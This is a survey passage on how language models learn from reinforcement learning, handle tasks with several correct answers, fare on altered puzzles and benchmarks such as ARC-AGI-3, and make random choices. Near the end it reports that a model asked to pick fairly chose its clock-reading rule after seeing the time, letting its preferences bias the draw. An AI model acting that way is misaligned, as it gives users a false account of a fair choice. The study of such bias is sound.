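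The way GRPO works makes this plausible, because the model learns from a group of attempts only if the group contains both successes and failures. If the model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, a group of 16 contains both 56% of the time. The chance falls to 0.16% if the model solves the problem in 0.01% of attempts, and to 1.6% if it solves it in 99.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could apply the same arithmetic in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. After reinforcement learning, models could do this only if their original training data had included some simple problems from the new setting. A 1% share was enough, but 0.1% was too little. Adding a stage of ordinary training before reinforcement learning, using problems near the edge of the model's ability, improved results on the hardest problems by a further 10.8% for the same amount of computation.

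This account predicts sharpening in the tests by Yue and colleagues, which used a kind of mathematics the models already knew well. It also fits Yuan and colleagues' model, which gained at large k only on the deeper nestings. Manufactoria looks like an exception because the original model never succeeded, but partial credit gave training a signal to learn from until complete successes began to appear, so the edge depends on the reward as well as on the model.

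Ma and Anand's results only partly fit this account. When their model knew only one-step programs, it could not solve two-step tasks, and the account correctly predicts no progress. But once the model could solve 20.4% of two-step tasks in 64 attempts, those tasks were at the edge of its ability by any reasonable definition. According to the account, reinforcement learning should then have extended what the model could solve, but it did not. Neither partial credit nor training on three-step tasks alone made a detectable difference.

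Ma and Anand suggest that the other studies drew on abilities from earlier training, whereas their model had none for this language. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Manufactoria language was also new. A more likely reason is that Ma and Anand's models had to write the program directly, without trying and rejecting ideas. One version that wrote out reasoning first did no better, but its reasoning followed examples they had generated artificially. They did not test a model that was free to explore and backtrack.

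The account also barely covers what the training problems must contain, which matters as well as their difficulty. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), models practised operations on data structures, such as inserting or deleting an item in a list. Some practised single operations and others sequences. Single operations often improved with practice, but this carried over poorly to sequences, while practice on sequences mostly helped with both. In another task, models had to split a calculation into branches and merge the results. They were already close to perfect on the separate steps, but those that had practised only the steps fell to almost zero on longer versions of the full task.

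The account can explain the branching result, because steps a model has already mastered leave no room for improvement. It does not explain why models that did improve on single operations still failed to combine them. He and colleagues point out that an early mistake in a sequence spoils everything after it, and that later steps start from situations that practice on single steps may never produce. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps correctly only 36% of the time, if its errors are independent.

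Practice on combinations seems to help with ordinary mathematics too. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69% accuracy on chains of three problems after training on linked pairs, compared with 40% after training on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the averages were 78% and 58%. Because these are averages over eight attempts, they can't show whether the models solved any problems they were previously unable to solve.

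The bouncing-ball problems are the main counterexample, because the model practised each complication separately and could still combine them. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that one program can include separate code for gravity and for a moving container, whereas a mathematics problem that needs two skills may also need an idea that connects them.

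## Experiments on tasks with several correct answers

Many tasks have several right answers, but the training data often contain only one. Neuhaus and colleagues' route-finding model improved when they trained it on every shortest route instead of one per map, though it still returned a single route. Other researchers have trained models to produce several answers, or to keep several candidate answers while working towards one.

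### Learning every shortest path

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to imitate classical algorithms, such as those that find paths through a graph. The training examples in CLRS, the field's standard benchmark, come from running each algorithm with a fixed tie-breaking rule, so a network learns one solution per graph.

Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, first tried to get other solutions out of such a network by renumbering the points of the graph and asking again. Over five renumberings, it returned the same solution every time, apart from the new numbers. They then changed the training data:

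1. Run the algorithm 20 times on each graph, breaking ties at random.
2. For each point, record how often each other point came just before it in the solution. Call that other point its parent.
3. Train the network to output these frequencies.
4. Build complete solutions by drawing parents at random from the network's output.

Kujawa and colleagues did this for Bellman-Ford, which finds the shortest paths from one point to all the others, and depth-first search, which explores a graph by following links as far as they go before backing up. They trained on graphs with 4 to 16 points and drew five solutions for each test graph. For each algorithm, the table gives results for one way of drawing solutions. The last column shows the results when the network's output is replaced with the true frequencies, which a perfect network would produce.

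| Algorithm | Points in the graph | Distinct solutions | Valid, from the network | Valid, from the true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest paths | 16 | 39% | 90% | 100% |
| Shortest paths | 64 | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 5 | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Depth-first search | 16 | 100% | 14% | 18% |
| Depth-first search | 64 | 100% | 3% | 5% |

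(A figure of 20% means that all five solutions were the same, which is expected on tiny graphs with only one shortest path to each point. For depth-first search, another table in the same paper gives lower rates for the network: 50% valid at 5 points and none at 16.)

The errors on the two algorithms have different causes. With shortest paths, the true frequencies always gave valid solutions, so the errors at 64 points came from the network, which had never trained on graphs that large. With depth-first search, even the true frequencies rarely gave valid solutions. Suppose three points, 0, 1 and 2, are all linked to each other. A search from 0 goes either to 1 and then 2, or to 2 and then 1, so 0 is the parent of 1 half the time and the parent of 2 half the time. Drawing the two parents independently can make 0 the parent of both, which no depth-first search does. The model that answered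 AA when the right answers were AB and BA had the same problem. Shortest paths avoid it because each point can take any parent that lies on a shortest path to it, whatever parents the other points take.

The drawing method also helps find the shortest paths. It compares the lengths of several candidate paths and keeps the shortest, so the network doesn't have to be exactly right.

### Planning an answer before starting it

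The riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." ends with its punchline, but whoever wrote it must have thought of the punchline first. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, built four small tasks that need this kind of planning and have a great many right answers:

- Sibling discovery: name two children of the same parent, then the parent. There are 5 parents with 500 children each.
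- Triangle discovery: name three points that are all linked to one another in a graph of 999 points.
- Circle construction: list links between nine points, in scrambled order, that join up into a ring.
- Line construction: do the same for a line.

In the two discovery tasks, the model has to learn the family tree or the graph from examples alone. The score is the share of outputs that are correct, different from one another and absent from the training data.

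Nagarajan and colleagues argue that ordinary language-model training is short-sighted on such tasks because the model learns to predict each symbol from the correct symbols before it. In sibling discovery, the parent comes last, so the model can identify it from the two children already shown. Training therefore does little to teach the model to choose a parent before producing the children. Instead, the model has to learn which second child can follow each first child, almost as if every pair of siblings were a separate fact. There are about 1.25 million pairs, counting both orders, but only 2,500 links between parents and children. The main experiment used 50,000 training examples, plenty for learning the links but far too few to cover the pairs.

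An alternative called teacherless training makes the model predict the whole answer at once, with meaningless filler in place of the earlier symbols, so it can no longer infer the parent from the children. Adding this to ordinary training raised the score of Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, nearly fivefold on the discovery tasks. With ordinary training alone, Gemma lost most of its marks by repeating training examples.

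Putting the parent first also helped ordinary training, as the argument implies. But ordinary training with this order still did worse than teacherless training with the original order, so the order of the symbols can't fully explain the gap between the two methods. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with enough data. Teacherless training helped a model with 86 million parameters much less or not at all, and on news summaries it made larger models' outputs only slightly more varied.

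### Fixing the randomness at the start

Language models usually produce varied answers by drawing each word at random according to the predicted probabilities. Nagarajan and colleagues tested another method, called seed-conditioning. They put an unrelated random string of ten capital letters in front of each training example and gave the model new strings in the test. During the test, the model always output its most probable next symbol, so only the string could change the answer.

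The answers were varied and often original. Gemma models trained without the strings scored close to zero, even with random sampling at every symbol. They showed mode collapse, which means returning only one or a few answers when many are equally good.

In principle, the two methods can produce the same answers, because any distribution over whole answers can be broken down into probabilities for each symbol given the ones before it. But the calculation may be much harder with one method than the other. To draw the first word of a riddle with the right probability, a model has to add up the probabilities of all the riddles that start with each possible word, then do the same at the second word for the riddles still possible. If the random string has already determined the punchline, the model has only one riddle to work out. A single early draw can also coordinate choices that have to fit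 together, such as the three links of a triangle.

Nagarajan and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation and say they do not understand why arbitrary strings work at all. Xie and Smidt's random arrows work in much the same way, supplying the randomness as an input and leaving the rest of the calculation fixed.

In the smaller model, the strings' advantage on the discovery tasks depended on a common software setting that allows only the 50 most probable symbols at each step, a severe limit when a parent has 500 children. The strings made no difference to the variety of news summaries. A seeded model also still gives one answer at a time, so the user does not see the others.

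### Mixture density networks

When the output is a number, squared loss leads a model to average the tied answers. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed the mixture density network, which outputs the description of a whole distribution instead. The distribution is a sum of K bell curves:

p(y | x) = w₁·N(y; m₁, s₁) + … + w_K·N(y; m_K, s_K)

Here N(y; m, s) is the height at y of a bell curve with centre m and width s. For each input x, the network outputs the centres, widths and weights, and the weights add up to 1. Training minimises the average of −ln p(y | x) over the examples.

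Suppose the right answer is +1 or −1 with equal odds. If the network predicts one bell curve, the best centre is 0 and the best width is 1, for an average loss of 1.42. This prediction still blends the two answers, although its width does indicate that 0 is unreliable. If the network predicts two curves, it can represent the tie by placing one at +1 and one at −1, each with a weight of one half. When both have a width of 0.1, the average loss is −0.69 and the probability of anything near 0 is almost zero.

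One of Bishop's examples was a robot arm that can reach the same spot with its elbow up or down. Averaging the two sets of joint angles puts the hand in a different spot.

Narrowing the curves lowers the loss without limit in this example, so the designer has to set a minimum width. The designer also has to choose the number of curves in advance. If there are two curves and three tied answers, the network has to blend some of the answers or leave one out. If the software reports only the mean of the distribution, the answer is 0 again.

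### Diffusion models and a robot that can pass on either side

Diffusion models, which also generate images, don't need a fixed number of answers. Suppose a robot has to get past an obstacle, and its human demonstrators went left (−1) and right (+1) equally often. At 0 it hits the obstacle. Training works like this:

1. Take a demonstrated value, +1 or −1.
2. Add random noise of a chosen size s to get a noisy value x.
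3. Give the network x and s, and train it with squared loss to recover the original value.

The loss still makes the network average, but now over the demonstrations that could have produced x. In this example the best estimate is tanh(x/s²). It is close to 0 when the noise is large, because x then gives little information about the side, and close to +1 or −1 when the noise is small.

To make a plan, the software starts from pure noise. It uses the network to compute an estimate, moves x part of the way towards it, lowers the noise level to match, and repeats. If x starts at 2 and each step halves both the noise level and the remaining distance to the estimate, the plan develops as follows.

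| Noise level s | Current x | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

The robot uses the last estimate, 0.99, as its plan and goes right. Starting from x = −2 gives −0.99, so it goes left. Positive and negative starts are equally likely, so half the plans go right and half go left. The theorem about continuous functions still applies, since a start at exactly 0 ends at 0 and starts close to it can end between the two plans. Using more and smaller steps makes such starts rarer.

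In *Diffusion Policy* (2023), Cheng Chi and colleagues tested a diffusion model on real and simulated robots. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block and could go round it on either side. The diffusion model used both sides over many runs but kept to one within each run. A network that output a mixture of bell curves favoured one side.

This ability may not explain why diffusion models do well in robotics. In *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), Chaoyi Pan and colleagues compared them with regression on common robot benchmarks and concluded that the advantage came mainly from computing the action in several supervised steps. A regression model with just two steps did about as well. These benchmarks may contain few real ties, which would make them a poor test of how models handle ties.

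A diffusion language model with 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a conventional language model of similar size on Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks. This diffusion model starts from blanks instead of noisy numbers.

### Keeping options open during the calculation

A model may also need to keep several options open while working towards a single answer. In an ordinary chain of thought, it chooses one word at each step and continues from there. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this choice. Their method, Coconut, feeds the list of numbers from the model's last layer, which would normally determine the next word, back in as the next input. They call each such list a continuous thought.

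"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" tests Coconut, a method in which a model feeds its internal state back in as input instead of writing out each reasoning step. The experiments fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on puzzles called ProsQA. Each puzzle gives made-up facts, such as that every dax is a wug, and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The model has to find a chain of facts that links the thing to its category, and many chains are dead ends. Coconut got 97.0% of the puzzles right, compared with 77.5% for a written chain of thought. On school mathematics, Coconut got 34.1% right, compared with 42.9% for the written chain of thought.

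Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that continuous thoughts can in principle search many paths at once. The task is to tell which of two points can be reached from a starting point by following one-way links. In their construction, each point has its own vector (a list of numbers), and the thought after c steps is the sum of the vectors of all points within c links of the start, scaled to a standard length. A two-layer transformer therefore needs only about D steps, where D is the largest number of links needed to get from one point to another.

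In the best known result, written chains need a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points. For 100 points and D = 10, that is something like 10,000 steps, compared with about 10 for the construction by Zhu and colleagues. But nobody has proved that written chains need so many, and Zhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. A drawback of their construction is that the vectors must get longer as the number of possible points grows.

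A two-layer model trained from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps answered nearly all of them correctly when it used continuous thoughts, but only about 75% when it used a written chain. A 12-layer model with a written chain got 83%. Guessing would get 50%. The continuous thoughts were more similar to the vectors of reachable points than to those of unreachable ones, even though each training example showed only one path.

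*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same team, offers an explanation for a simplified model. During training, the strength with which the model follows links rises and then levels off, so the model never follows one path exclusively. In earlier analyses of training without continuous thoughts, similar quantities grew without limit. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) extends the analysis of training and derives a condition on the network's activity that the original proof had assumed.

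The evidence is much weaker for models that start out as ordinary language models. Hao and colleagues trained their model in stages, replacing the written steps one at a time. When they used the same stages but removed the written steps without replacing them, the model still got 95.5% on ProsQA. So most of the gain over written chains came from the training schedule.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, confirmed this by deleting the continuous thoughts from trained models. Accuracy fell by at most 1 percentage point in four fine-tuned models, which had learned to find the answer directly from the question. It fell from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model trained from scratch, whose thoughts did give substantial probability to several possible next steps. Width mattered more than depth, as one might expect if the options have to share one list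 of numbers. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 wide layers got 96.0% and one with 12 narrow layers got 72.4%.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested a method that needs no training, which feeds a model a weighted average of its candidate next words. Inside a 32-billion-parameter model, this had almost the same effect as feeding it the single most probable word, because the model usually gave that word nearly all the probability. But when they gave another model equal mixtures of words, its last layers still narrowed each mixture to very few words. This tendency grew over the course of the model's original training, so learning to predict the next word seems to cause it.

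*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) argues that committing to a word also has advantages, because it discards small errors, as rounding does, whereas a continuous thought passes them on. By the paper's formula, if every step magnifies an existing error by 10%, the expected squared error after 20 steps is about 211 times that of a single step. If every step shrinks it by 10%, the figure is about 5 times. Accumulating errors could explain Coconut's weaker results on school mathematics. However, the paper's proof that written chains are immune covers only errors too small to change any word, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

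Superposition does not make a model express a tie, even where it works. Only one of the two answers to a ProsQA puzzle is right, so the model keeps several paths open rather than several correct answers, and it still outputs one answer. Coconut also generates its thoughts without random sampling, so it produces the same thoughts each time it runs on the same puzzle, while a written chain can take a different path each time. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, cites Xu and Sato, who found that written chains work better for tasks that rely on random sampling to approximate a solution.

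## Tests of language models on altered and unfamiliar problems

People outside an AI company can't choose what its language models learn from, so they test the models by varying the questions. They often take a problem that a model solves and change its names, numbers or rules without making it harder. A model that has learned a general method should do equally well on the new version. If its accuracy falls, its earlier success depended on something that the change removed.

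Accuracy that holds steady when a problem is altered is harder to interpret, because testers can't see the training data and the altered version may be in it too. Exam results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people did better on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, while the models tested did worse. One possible reason is that the models had trained on the 2024 problems.

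Some of the same researchers at Apple had published a test of altered problems, called GSM-Symbolic, in 2024. They turned school word problems into templates and had a program fill in new names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and by as much as 65% when they added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, the remark was that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted those five.

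### Alice's sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, used an even simpler problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions:

| Version | Alice's brothers | Alice's sisters | Right answer |
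|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4 was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. Each rate came from 60 attempts, so the standard error was at most about 6 percentage points, too small for chance to explain the difference. GPT-4o averaged 65% across the versions, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 43%. Most other models scored below 20%, and some that did well on standard exams scored zero.

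Three control questions about the same kind of family helped show where the models went wrong. One asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original question. Most of the models got the control questions right nearly every time, including some that had scored zero on the original. They could therefore read the puzzle, add the numbers and work out that Alice is a girl, but they were unreliable at taking the brother's point of view and counting Alice among his sisters.

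Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised scores, although the word "she" already gave that information. Even with this help, GPT-4o did well only on versions 2 and 4, where Alice has one or two sisters, and did much worse when she has four or six sisters. This may be because small families are more common in puzzles on the web. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help with the difficult versions, because that answer was wrong. The models also defended wrong answers with confident explanations, so a user had no warning that a different number of sisters might have changed the result.

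*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), the published version of the study, reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did clearly better than ordinary language models, but their accuracy still varied widely between equivalent versions of a problem. Both models are almost two years old or older, so newer ones may not have this problem.

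These puzzles require little extrapolation. No number is above seven, and the versions are the same length and kind. This makes the failures more surprising and suggests that a model can be unreliable even on very familiar kinds of problems.

### The dispute over longer puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* tested a larger change, in the length of the solution. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles whose size they could increase while keeping the rules the same:

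- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n discs to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker jumping: swap n red and n blue pieces along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River crossing: take pairs of people across in a small boat, with limits on who may be together.
- Blocks world: rearrange stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible.

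"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, with similar models that answer more directly. The direct models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, although most were well below their output limits.

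Giving the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse, a result Marcus emphasized. But the procedure appears in many programming textbooks, so the models had probably already learned it.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objects that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out an answer. It makes three main criticisms, some of which hold up better than others.

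One possible explanation for the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is that they reached the limit on how much they could write. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. If each move takes ten tokens, the full list of moves for 13 discs needs about 82,000, so no model could have written it. But the list for eight discs needs only about 2,600, and the models were already beginning to fail there.

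Another criticism is that some of the puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, and such a boat can take at most five pairs across under these rules, so failing with six isn't evidence of a weakness in the model. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and it made its first illegal move after about four moves.

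The reply also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, and that testers should accept other forms of answer. Both points seem right. River crossing takes fewer moves than the repetitive Tower of Hanoi, but it requires a search. A model can show that it has learned the method for the Tower of Hanoi by writing a few lines of code that print the moves for any number of discs. Shojaee and colleagues asked for the moves themselves, so they instead measured whether a model can follow a rule hundreds of times without running code.

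A fixed chance of error at each move doesn't fully explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. If it solved 95% of those puzzles and was equally likely to slip at every move, it should have solved about 66% of puzzles with eight discs, which take 255 moves. But almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were right at that size. It also made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 discs, and fewer than 50 with 12. Longer puzzles seem to have made the model less reliable from the start.

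Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts this critique with the gold medals that reasoning models soon won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two results are compatible because an olympiad proof needs a good idea and perhaps a few pages of argument, while the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves without an error. The puzzles tested models from early 2025 and are weak evidence about whether a model can find a good idea.

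### Three kinds of new mathematics problem

*OMEGA* distinguishes three ways a mathematics problem can be new and tests each separately, using problems that a program generates from 40 templates.

An exploratory problem is a larger version of a familiar one, such as counting the rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on an 8-sided one. A compositional problem requires combining two familiar skills. A transformative problem looks familiar, but the usual method becomes too slow to be practical.

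One transformative problem involves making words from a supply of letters. In training, a model might have to count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by working through the cases. In the test, the words have n letters and the supply is n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. There are now far too many cases to list, but almost every word is possible. Three letters give 3ⁿ words of length n, and the supply rules out only the three that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

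*OMEGA* first tested four reasoning models from early 2025 on problems of increasing size. All four scored near the maximum on the smallest problems, but their scores fell towards zero as the problems grew, although the solutions would have fitted within the models' output limits. Ai2, the research institute behind much of the work, reports in its summary of the paper that in about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

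The team also applied reinforcement learning to a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 problems at a time, to control at least part of its training.

| What was new in the test | Effect of training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on average |
| Somewhat larger problems | Accuracy rose by 19 points on average |
| Two practised skills combined | Usually rose by less than 6 points |
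| A different method needed | Little or no gain, with accuracy often at 0% |

The gains on larger problems did not extend far. When the task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at the hardest of five levels stayed at 3% even after training on the other four. On one set of transformative problems, about the rank of a matrix, the model's score fell from 70% before training to 40% afterwards. Practice with the usual method apparently displaced a better one that the model already had.

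"New" here means absent from those 1,000 problems. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard method that very likely appeared in the model's original training text. So these results mostly show that a small model often fails to use a method it was probably trained on. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can invent one. The poor results on combined skills also don't apply to every task, as Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball problems showed.

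### Rules that contradict what a model has learned

A tester can also state a new rule in the question. The model then has all the information it needs, so a wrong answer can't come from a tie between explanations. CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”* (2026) describes such a test by Aditya Thimmaiah and colleagues, in which models had to predict what short computer programs would do.

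In one version, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols. If "+" means subtract, then 5 + 3 is 2. In the other version, they gave the operations new symbols from the script of Caucasian Albanian, an extinct language, so that no familiar meaning could interfere. Each model had to predict a program's final result, the rules that applied and the sequence of steps.

Of 11 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently well on all three tasks, and it too failed when the programs had nested loops or other complex structure. That model came out in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The failure on complex programs resembles the one on long puzzles and may have more to do with the number of steps than with the strange rules, because a model can lose track of its position in nested loops even when "+" has its usual meaning.

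### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to avoid familiar material altogether. The first two versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids, much like those Ma and Anand used. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. A system's score depends on the levels it completes and on how many actions it needs compared with people.

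People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the best AI systems scored below 1% at first. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one set-up and 62.7% in another. The newest figures, in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), are from 4 December.

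| Model | Date of the result | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to this surrounding software.

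The software clearly affects scores. OpenAI had already shown in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same two changes helped GPT-5.6 Sol complete all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. But neither change gives the model any information about the games. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the set-up that keeps the model's reasoning arguably allows a fairer comparison with them. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, because every model uses the same software.

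ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they won. For a human baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This baseline is demanding because it leaves out people who gave up. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

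Astra's notes are also relevant to Marcus's old complaint that neural networks don't learn rules. The model invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the objects, their interactions and the order of planned moves. When it could run code, it wrote small programs to simulate the game and checked their predictions against what happened. This doesn't prove that the network works with symbols internally, since Zhao and colleagues' small models sometimes wrote wrong steps and still reached the right answer. But Astra described games that were new to it in symbols and played them well, so it has much of what Marcus said was missing, whether the symbols are inside the network or only in its notes and programs.

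How new the games were to the models can again only be inferred. The scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, but sample games of the same type have been public since March, and companies could have trained their models on those or on imitations. However, a high score does not require secret training by a large company. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on a public competition leaderboard for a system that ran offline on an openly available model and did not train on the test games.

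ARC Prize does not consider Astra's result proof of human-level general intelligence. The games are small, their rules never change, and the same action always has the same effect. A careful player can work them out by trial and error. According to Faisal, the next version, due in early 2027, will require new ideas. That would bring it closer to *OMEGA*'s transformative problems.

### Learning from tests on animals

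Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She describes AI as an "alien intelligence" and suggests adapting methods psychologists use with babies and animals.

Exams work for people partly because abilities tend to come together. Someone who can solve olympiad problems can also count Alice's brother's sisters, so nobody needs to check. Language models have not followed this pattern, so a tester can't infer success on an easy problem from success on a hard one, or failure on a hard problem from failure on an easy one. An altered problem can establish something narrower, that a particular model in a particular set-up relied on a feature that should not have mattered. Even then, the tester needs controls like the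 question about the total number of girls, and has to rule out obstacles such as a limit on answer length.

Mitchell's cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans usually got them wrong. The horse had been watching for small, unintended movements that people made when it reached the right number. Harder sums would not have revealed this, because the questioners would have known those answers too.

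## Tests of how language models handle ties

To test how a model handles ties, researchers ask the same question dozens or hundreds of times in separate conversations, swap the order of the options, or add an option such as "not enough information". A single "heads" shows little because it is a valid result for a coin toss, whereas a single wrong answer can show that a model fails to count Alice's brother's sisters.

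These tests measure three abilities: choosing at random when asked, saying that two options are equal, and noticing that a question has no definite answer. A model can have one of these abilities without another. For example, it might correctly state that heads and tails are equally likely and still answer "heads" every time it is asked to pick one.

### Choosing at random

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to output "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, repeating each request 100 times. When the stated probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro output "1" only 2% of the time. When it was just above 50%, Gemini output "1" nearly 100% of the time. The other seven models behaved similarly. Raising Gemini's temperature (a setting that controls how random its outputs are) to the maximum made almost no difference.

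In one test, a fragment of genetic material matched genes A and B equally well, and a language model had to assign it to one of them. Of the fragments that matched only one gene, 1,000 had matched A and 1,500 had matched B. All five models tested correctly calculated that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they almost never did. If a laboratory used such a model to sort 1,000 ambiguous fragments, the model would assign nearly all of them to B instead of about 600.

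Always choosing the more likely side is the best way to predict the flips of a biased coin. The models may therefore have treated a request for a mix of answers as a request for a prediction.

When the stated probability of each word was exactly 50%, small biases decided the choice. Gemini picked "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, but it never picked "sun" when its stated probability dropped to 49%. The bias was strong enough to break the tie but too weak to outweigh a difference of one percentage point in the instruction.

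Newer models have the same problem. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the stated probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier option, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies.

Foster also shows how an average can mislead. In one version of a game, both moves were equally good, and the best strategy was to choose between them at random. All six models chose whichever move came first in the prompt at least 96% of the time. Each move came first in half of the prompts, so the models chose each one about 50% of the time overall, even though their choices were almost entirely predictable from the order of the moves.

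When the models had access to their earlier choices, they split them too evenly between the options. Foster had the open model Gemma 4 make ten choices in a row at even odds, and all 48 of its sequences contained exactly five of each option. Ten flips of a fair coin give five heads and five tails only about a quarter of the time.

The language of a request can affect how a model breaks a tie. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested seven models with their reasoning switched off. When asked to toss a coin, GPT-5.1 answered "heads" 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered "tails" in English and "heads" in French. In another test, the models had to pick at random from four pictures of a rose, which were identical except that one had a blur too slight for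 people to notice casually. Claude picked the blurred rose in 44 of 50 English trials. Options that look equal to a person may therefore differ as inputs to a model, and any difference can break the tie.

### Preferences behind a random pick

A biased coin toss is mostly harmless, but the bias matters more if it follows a model's preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to settle a debate between friends by picking one of two leisure activities completely at random. In separate conversations, the models had scored each of 100 activities from 0 to 100. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

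Betley and colleagues then gave the models a clock that reads to a millionth of a second. A model can easily use it to make a fair draw by deciding, before reading the clock, that an even last digit means the first activity. GPT-5.5 read the clock every time, but the correlation was still 0.53 because the model often chose the rule after it had seen the time. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. A coin has an obvious rule (heads for the first option), so the model has less freedom to choose one after seeing the result.

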